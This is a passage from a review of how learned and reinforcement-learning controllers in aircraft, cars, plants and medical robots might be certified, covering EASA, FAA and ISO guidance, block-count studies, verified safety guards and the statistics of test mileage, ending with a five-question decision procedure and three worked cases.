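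EASA has begun to turn the 2024 guidance into formal specifications, under terms of reference titled *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. It published the first proposal in November 2025 and accepted comments until 10 March 2026. The proposal covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them, and includes supervised and unsupervised learning. *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (Aviación al Día, 2025) describes RL as a future extension. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had yet to respond to the comments and that a second proposal would apply the framework to particular areas of aviation.

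In June 2026, EASA added RL to its draft guidance, which also covers advanced automation, in which a person may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) invited comments on the draft until 12 August. The agency has started to address the kind of controller discussed here, but its formal proposal lags behind its draft guidance.

The SAE and EUROCAE committee is writing its own process standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from August to mid-September 2025. In September, slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE has also listed 31 December 2026. EUROCAE describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities", but a frozen controller without added noise is deterministic. Engineers can repeat any test of it exactly,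 even though its behaviour is hard to predict from its weights.

### Frozen and learning systems

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a roadmap for AI safety in July 2024. It distinguishes "learned" systems, which are fixed before use, from "learning" systems, which change during operation. The roadmap sets out principles and plans for future work, so it does not approve either kind of system.

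The W-shaped process suits a frozen controller better than one that learns in flight, because it ends with the verification of a particular trained model. If the weights change in flight, that evidence no longer applies to the model on the aircraft. In its conference paper, EASA also asks for configuration control and monitoring after release. A developer can meet these requirements by collecting flight data, retraining on the ground and releasing a new version with new evidence, but this is much slower than learning from one control step to the next.

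Some controllers that adapt in flight may fit the older standards well. In the model-reference controller described earlier, the update rule is a fixed equation and the gain k is a number that the program stores. Engineers can trace the equation to a requirement, set limits for k and test them. A controller that updates thousands of network weights is harder to check because the weights have no obvious limits. SafeAdapt's verified ranges would give reviewers definite limits to check, but only for the original task.

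### Cars and industrial plants

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two car standards to AI. It covers safety requirements for AI components, the data used to develop them, the argument that they are safe, and monitoring once the cars are on the road. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish sooner than a full standard. A frozen network that changes only through software updates fits its approach because engineers can evaluate each new version before release, which they could not do if a car changed its network's weights while driving.

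ISO 26262 also lets engineers reduce the evidence needed for the network by dividing a safety requirement between components. For example, a requirement at the highest level, D, can be divided so that one component, such as a braking guard, meets all of Level D and the other, such as a neural network, needs only ordinary quality management. The guard must be able to meet the requirement alone, and the two components must be sufficiently independent.

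Industrial plants often have this separation already. A chemical reactor may have one controller for normal operation and a separate system that shuts it down in an emergency. Suppose that a learned controller causes an emergency once in 10,000 hours, and the shutdown system fails in one emergency out of 1,000. If the failures are independent, an accident occurs about once in 10 million hours. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting the controller's rate of one emergency in 10,000 hours would take 30,000 hours without an emergency. That is about three and a half years on one plant, or much less in a fast, accurate simulator.

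IEC 61508 provides very little guidance on learned controllers. At its three higher safety integrity levels, it advises against using AI to correct faults, but this applies to handling faults during operation, not to a frozen network that controls a plant. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from January 2024, is more useful. It divides AI technology into three classes, and existing safety standards are sufficient for the first. For the second, developers can identify additional properties and methods that would make the system acceptable, and for the third they can't. A small frozen network with a completed proof would probably belong in the second class. The report also considers how a system uses AI, including cases like the reactor, where the AI only affects how often the safety system has to act. The report contains no binding requirements, but ISO and IEC have since begun work on a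 specification, TS 22440, to provide them.

### What block counts measure

Two studies by Yusuf and Gaaloul examine the structure of controllers instead of their behaviour. Engineers build a Simulink model by connecting blocks that each perform an operation, such as adding two signals or limiting one. In the 2025 paper, Yusuf and Gaaloul compare a traditional and a learned version of eight systems. They report that the learned versions have 25.7% more relevant blocks, meaning those that contribute to control, data processing or decisions, and 20.5% more connections.

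The paper's own averages give smaller increases. The number of relevant blocks rises from 116.5 to 141.5, or 21.5%, and the number of connections from 274.25 to 312, or 13.8%. Neither average describes the individual systems well.

| System | Relevant blocks, traditional | Relevant blocks, learned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam condenser | 35 | 89 | +154% |
| Rocket landing | 76 | 107 | +41% |
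| Wind turbine | 88 | 159 | +81% |
| Automatic parking | 89 | 173 | +94% |
| Chemical reactor | 129 | 116 | −10% |
| Cruise control | 142 | 211 | +49% |
| Fuel control | 154 | 191 | +24% |
| Lane keeping | 219 | 86 | −61% |

The largest increase is in the system that began with the fewest blocks, and the largest decrease is in the one that began with the most. This would make sense if the learned controllers came with similar supporting blocks whatever they replaced. In their 2026 study of 62 models, Yusuf and Gaaloul point out that the 23 RL controllers share a standard template and have nearly identical composition, which supports this explanation. The extra blocks may therefore reflect the software used to build these controllers more than the fact that they learn.

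Block counts also leave out most of what makes a network hard to verify. A whole network can sit inside a single block, so doubling its neurons may not change the count. The counts also don't predict test results. The learned controllers for lane keeping and the reactor have fewer blocks, yet Song and colleagues never falsified the DDPG versions in their searches and nearly always falsified the traditional ones.

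Much of a controller's model is ordinary software. In the 2026 study, ports, subsystems and similar connecting parts make up about 69% of the blocks in traditional controllers and 72% in AI-enabled ones. Engineers can apply the usual standards to these parts in both kinds of controller.

### Missing limits and traceability

The 2026 study's most relevant finding for approval is that fewer AI-enabled controllers contain blocks that limit a signal or how fast it changes. Such blocks appear in 4 of the 31 AI-enabled models (12.9%), compared with 10 of the 31 traditional ones (32.3%). Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that safety constraints have moved from the visible model into training, where reviewers can't see them.

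The breakdown by type of controller weakens the comparison.

| Type of controller | Models | Models with such blocks |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 11 | 8 |
| Other traditional | 20 | 2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 23 | 0 |
| Other AI-enabled | 8 | 4 |

Half of the AI-enabled controllers outside the RL template have these blocks, a larger share than among traditional controllers. The overall gap comes mainly from comparing PID controllers with 23 copies of the RL template, which lacks them. None of the six MPC controllers has such a block, although MPC usually has explicit limits inside its optimisation. An RL controller can also have a limit that isn't counted, because many actor networks end with a function that keeps the output within a fixed range. The count also includes blocks that model friction, which aren't safety limits.

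Yusuf and Gaaloul's concern about traceability is still reasonable. Suppose a car must never request more than 3 m/s² of braking. A limiter enforces this for every input, and a reviewer can trace it to the requirement and test it in minutes. A reward that penalises harder braking only makes such braking less likely. The reviewer would have to find the penalty in the training code, then test or verify the network to see whether the penalty worked.

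Reviewers may also fail to notice that a limit is missing. Yusuf and Gaaloul showed 13 practitioners pictures of 12 models. On a scale from 0 to 2, the practitioners gave the one RL controller an average of 1.0 for the presence of constraint blocks, although none of the study's RL controllers contains such a block. Only 5 of the 13 recognised a neural condenser controller as AI-enabled. The group was small and saw only pictures, but the result is a reason not to rely on visual review alone.

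Engineers can enforce a limit on the command simply by adding a limiter after the network. A requirement about the plant, such as a minimum gap, needs a guard that accounts for the car's motion. In both cases, the safety requirement again leads to code that a reviewer can read.

Yusuf and Gaaloul also want design tools to display rewards, penalties and training environments as part of the model. Reviewers could use this record to spot omissions before testing begins. In the MathWorks cruise control example, a reviewer would see at once that the gap is missing. The record can't prove, however, that the network learned what its designers intended.

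## When does added flexibility justify weaker guarantees?

Manganaris and colleagues suggest that the complexity that makes learned robot policies useful also limits how confident engineers can be in them. If so, engineers will sometimes have to choose between a controller that performs better and one backed by better evidence. Some people would demand as much assurance for a learned controller as for the one it replaces. Others would allow it only inside a verified guard, and still others would accept it once statistics show that it reduces total harm.

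### Equal assurance

The demand for equal assurance has a long history outside AI. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) finds versions of a "no worse than the existing system" principle in transport safety, US medical regulation, and standards for industrial and car electronics. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives a reason for this demand. The risk analysis of an aircraft or a chemical plant uses a failure rate for each part, including the computer, so nobody can demonstrate the figure for the whole aircraft or plant without demonstrating the computer's.

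One difficulty is that the existing system may never have been shown to meet its target. For example, Littlewood and Strigini note that authorities certified aircraft software on evidence of good practice. Two systems with equivalent paperwork also may not be equally safe. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that developers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk.

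"No worse" can also be ambiguous, as when a new alarm misses fewer dangers but gives more false alarms. If regulators treat safety as the complete absence of risk, they may keep a technology off the road, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025).

Supporters can reply that equal assurance requires a comparison, not perfection. Where the target is beyond what anyone can demonstrate, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, describe setting a less strict requirement, at least at first. They prefer making an open political decision about acceptable risk to claiming more than the technical evidence supports. This reply is reasonable when a learned controller replaces an older one, but it helps little when there is no older controller to compare it with.

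### A verified guard

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommended putting safety functions in separate, simple subsystems, as independent as possible of the main controller. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) extends this advice to learned components. The safety subsystems need more assurance than the learned component they monitor, so keeping AI out of them is reasonable. On this view, weak evidence about the learned component itself is acceptable.

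Critics of such designs worry that both parts may fail together. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* discusses redundant programs that each fail about once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still have a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. The paper also cites an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint errors than independence would predict.

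This objection is weaker when the guard's proof covers every command the network could send, as the stopping-distance proof does, because such a proof doesn't assume independence. The guard can still fail if it shares sensors or power with the network, or if the proof uses a wrong figure for the brakes.

Judging how well a guard works from road data can also be hard. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows or overrides a planned manoeuvre. If its log records errors without distinguishing false alarms from missed dangers, even a cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic. Sorting the errors also takes work. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what the car would have done otherwise.

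### Lower total harm

For self-driving cars, this criterion is usually called positive risk balance. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes an industry definition under which automated vehicles must reduce the risk in traffic, which includes crashing less often on average than an average human driver. When Kalra and Paddock wrote *Driving to Safety* for the research organisation RAND, crashes were killing about 32,000 people a year in the United States, and human error caused more than 90% of crashes. If a learned driver were safer, delaying its use until there was a proof would lead to more deaths.

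However, average risk can fall while some groups face more danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that the risk to vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians, could rise. In an invented example, total deaths might fall from 100 to 80 while pedestrian deaths rose from 10 to 20. Regulators can set a separate limit for each group, but if a group accounts for a tenth of all deaths, showing that its death rate has not risen takes about ten times as many miles as showing this for the overall rate.

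Even for the population as a whole, it may be impossible to collect the evidence before the cars go on sale.

### How much testing a claim needs

If failures occur independently at a constant rate *r* per hour, the probability of seeing none in *n* hours is e^(−rn). This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives the 3/*n* rule. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7, so supporting a rate of one failure per billion hours takes 4.7 billion hours of testing instead of 3 billion.

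Testing many copies of a system at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait for the first failure is about 114,000 years with ten copies on test, and 114 years with 10,000.

A different school of statistics gives much the same answer. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the failure rate and update it with the test results. Littlewood and Strigini show that if an assessor starts with no useful belief and sees *t* failure-free hours, the probability of another *s* hours without a failure is

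t/(t + s).

After 1,000 good hours, the system has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000.

Cars have a less demanding target, since American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that they are no worse than human drivers. This would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. If the cars' fatality rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would take the same fleet 8.8 billion miles of driving over 400 years, and about 96 people would die during the test. Injuries and crashes are more common than fatalities, so a few million miles without any could be enough to show that automated cars do no worse on those measures.

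In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system safety mailing list, one contributor asks why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day for 250 days a year, they would cover 275 million miles in about five months and 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. But a fleet of that size would mean the cars were already in general use, so the driving could not serve as a test before release.

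One compromise is to release the cars in stages. Salako and Muhammad cite work by Bishop and colleagues on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a small fleet operates first and its safe record justifies the next expansion. This limits how many people are exposed to the cars while their safety is most uncertain.

Simulation can supply far more test hours. In their 2011 paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but say the main doubt then shifts to the test software. For example, if the simulator models icy roads incorrectly, running it for a billion simulated hours will not reveal the error.

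### What prior evidence and guards are worth

Assessors usually know something about a car before it drives. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) calculate how much that knowledge can reduce the test driving needed. In their example, the developers aim for a car 100 times safer than human drivers, and an assessor has some confidence that they succeeded. The method then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with that belief. When no fatality has occurred, it assumes that a car that misses the design target is only just worse than a human driver, which makes it as hard as possible to distinguish from a good one.

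To be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. An assessor who starts out 90% confident already has odds of 9 to 1, so the driving evidence only has to roughly double them. The table gives the miles without a fatality needed for several starting levels of confidence. Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10% and 90%, and the others follow from their formula.

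| Confidence before testing that the design target is met | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor whose initial belief is 50% needs almost exactly as many miles as Kalra and Paddock's method requires. In the last row, the initial belief is strong enough that no testing is needed, so the source of that belief matters a great deal.

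A record of successful projects is a weak source of confidence. Under a simple model in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, a method that has succeeded in all of *k* projects will succeed in the next with probability (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2), or 90% after eight successes. But a success here means showing that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers, which by the 3/*n* rule would take about 27.5 billion miles for each of the eight projects. Zhao and colleagues consider a simple safety subsystem without learning a better source. It might only stop the car, and engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

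The reduction in required miles also depends on there being no fatalities. After one fatality, an assessor who started with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles to support a rate of 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles. An ordinary Bayesian calculation that starts with all rates equally likely gives 1.15 billion. Zhao and colleagues defend the larger figure, arguing that the ordinary calculation contains hidden optimistic assumptions.

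A guard can reduce the testing needed by splitting the reliability requirement between itself and the learned controller. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s, under which designers could not assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Suppose a guard achieves that figure and the whole system may fail once in a billion hours. The learned controller may then need the guard once in 100,000 hours. Showing each figure with 95% confidence takes 300,000 hours of operation in which the guard isn't needed and 30,000 successful demands on the guard, instead of 3 billion hours of failure-free operation of the whole system. Confidence in both figures together is then at least 90%. As with the reactor's shutdown system, the calculation assumes that the two fail independently.

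### Evidence after an update

Every fix can introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini argue that the only way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the new version for a long time without a failure. On the strictest reading, an update resets the count of failure-free hours to zero.

Zhao and colleagues let the old version's driving record count in proportion to the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. Suppose that old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which was just enough for approval in the example above.

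| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

A doubt of 1% therefore requires more than a quarter as much driving as the original test. Kalra and Paddock's fleet of 100 cars would need about ten months to drive 19 million miles, so a company that updates its software every month could not finish testing one version before releasing the next.

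If the assessor is 80% confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. This is because the assessment of the old version started from a stronger claim, 90% confidence that it met the design target. If the developers can justify that claim directly for the new version, they may do better to start the assessment again.

Changes in the surroundings raise the same problem. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city, assuming 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Here, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. They present this partial credit as an alternative to the common practice of reusing all the old evidence or none.

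### Proofs about models and tests of real systems

A proof covers only a model, so it can mislead in ways that testing doesn't, even though it seems to avoid these enormous numbers. Civil engineers allow for gaps between model and reality by building a bridge to carry more than its expected load. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software often has no comparable margin. A wrong proof also gives no hint of the true failure rate, whereas even a flawed test records what a real system did. The learned cruise controller that was safe with a linear car model but unsafe with a nonlinear one shows that the risk is real. Nobody seems to know how common such cases are. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody was collecting data on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false.

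Tests miss rare events. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Testing on 100 machines for a year would have about a 2% chance of revealing any given one of these faults.

The two methods work better together, because testing a proof's assumptions is easier than measuring the rate of a rare accident. The stopping-distance guard assumes that the brakes deliver 3 m/s². Suppose, with invented numbers, that the guard has to brake once in 10,000 hours, and that the brakes reach 3 m/s² in all of 3,000 test stops. By the 3/*n* rule, they fall short in fewer than one stop in 1,000, so weak brakes cause a collision less than once in 10 million hours, even if every shortfall leads to one. Supporting that figure by driving alone would take 30 million hours without a collision.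 Engineers would still have to test the radar and the software's timing in the same way, and the test stops would have to include wet roads and worn brakes.

### A decision procedure

These arguments suggest five questions:

1. **Is there an adequate traditional controller?** If so, it is the default, and engineers should tune it properly and put it through the same tests. Yusuf and Gaaloul likewise advise engineers to consider carefully whether reinforcement learning suits a task when other methods may be more stable and easier to interpret.
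2. **How large is the measured gain?** The measurement should include any guard the controller will need, since a guard can remove much of the benefit.
3. **How severe is a failure, and can it be reversed?** The answer sets the acceptable failure rate, and the 3/*n* rule then gives the amount of testing.
4. **Can a backup reach a safe state from wherever the learned controller may take the system?** If it can, a proof can cover the worst failures, and tests only have to show how often the backup steps in. If not, the learned controller has to meet the full target alone.
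5. **How often will the controller change?** If each version is replaced before its test is complete, the statistical evidence never catches up, and the safety case has to rest on something that stays fixed.

The numbers in the three cases below are illustrative, apart from those attributed to a source.

### Building cooling

An ordinary thermostat cools an office adequately. Suppose a learned controller uses 10% less electricity when the two run in alternate weeks. If the learned controller makes a mistake, the rooms become too warm over an hour or so and then cool down again. The thermostat can take over as a backup when the rooms reach 26°C.

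If the owner accepts one takeover per 1,000 hours, the test takes 3,000 hours, or about four months. Simulation could cut that to 20 minutes if the controller makes a decision every 15 minutes and each decision takes 0.1 s to simulate. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems of this kind, although they warn that slow systems often take longer to simulate too. The simulator would also have to model heatwaves accurately.

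The owner could reasonably install the learned controller without any proof about the network. Monthly retraining would change the network before a four-month test in the building could finish, but the thermostat's limit would stay the same. Installing it without proof would not be reasonable in a hospital operating theatre, where overheating could do lasting harm.

### Cruise control

Traditional controllers already handle cruise control adequately, and the benefit of replacing them is uncertain. Suppose a learned controller uses 2% less fuel. Collisions can kill, and test driving alone would take 275 million miles for each version of the controller to show that fatalities are no more frequent than with human drivers. The fuel saving would not justify using the controller without that evidence.

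The proof for the stopping-distance guard covers collisions with the car in front, whichever network is driving, so testing can concentrate on what the guard doesn't prevent, such as needless hard braking that causes a crash from behind. If the limit is one such event in 10,000 miles, ten cars can gather the evidence by driving 3,000 miles each without one. The company could repeat that test for every update. A learned cruise controller with the guard is therefore defensible, provided that the fuel saving remains when the guard is on. Otherwise the company should keep the traditional controller.

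### An operation that no surgeon can perform

Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 1993 that a moderately dependable surgical robot might reduce risk, partly because it could operate where human surgeons could not. Suppose 30% of patients with a condition die within a year, and only a robot with a learned controller can make the tiny movements needed to operate on them. The learned controller then has no traditional controller to match, and the possible gain is large.

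In this case a small trial can provide enough statistical evidence, because the alternative is so dangerous. If 60 patients have the operation and all survive the year, the 3/*n* rule gives an upper limit of 5% on the death rate. Even if six of them die, the upper limit is about 19%, still well below the alternative's 30%. A guard can limit the robot's force and reach, but stopping halfway through an operation may not be safe, so much of the evidence has to come from the patients. The hospital should not change the controller during the trial, since results from several versions would be hard to combine.

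Weaker guarantees are justified for these patients, who should know how limited the evidence is, but not for a similar operation in which human surgeons lose 1% of patients. The robot would need 300 of those operations in a row without a death just to show that it was no worse than they are.
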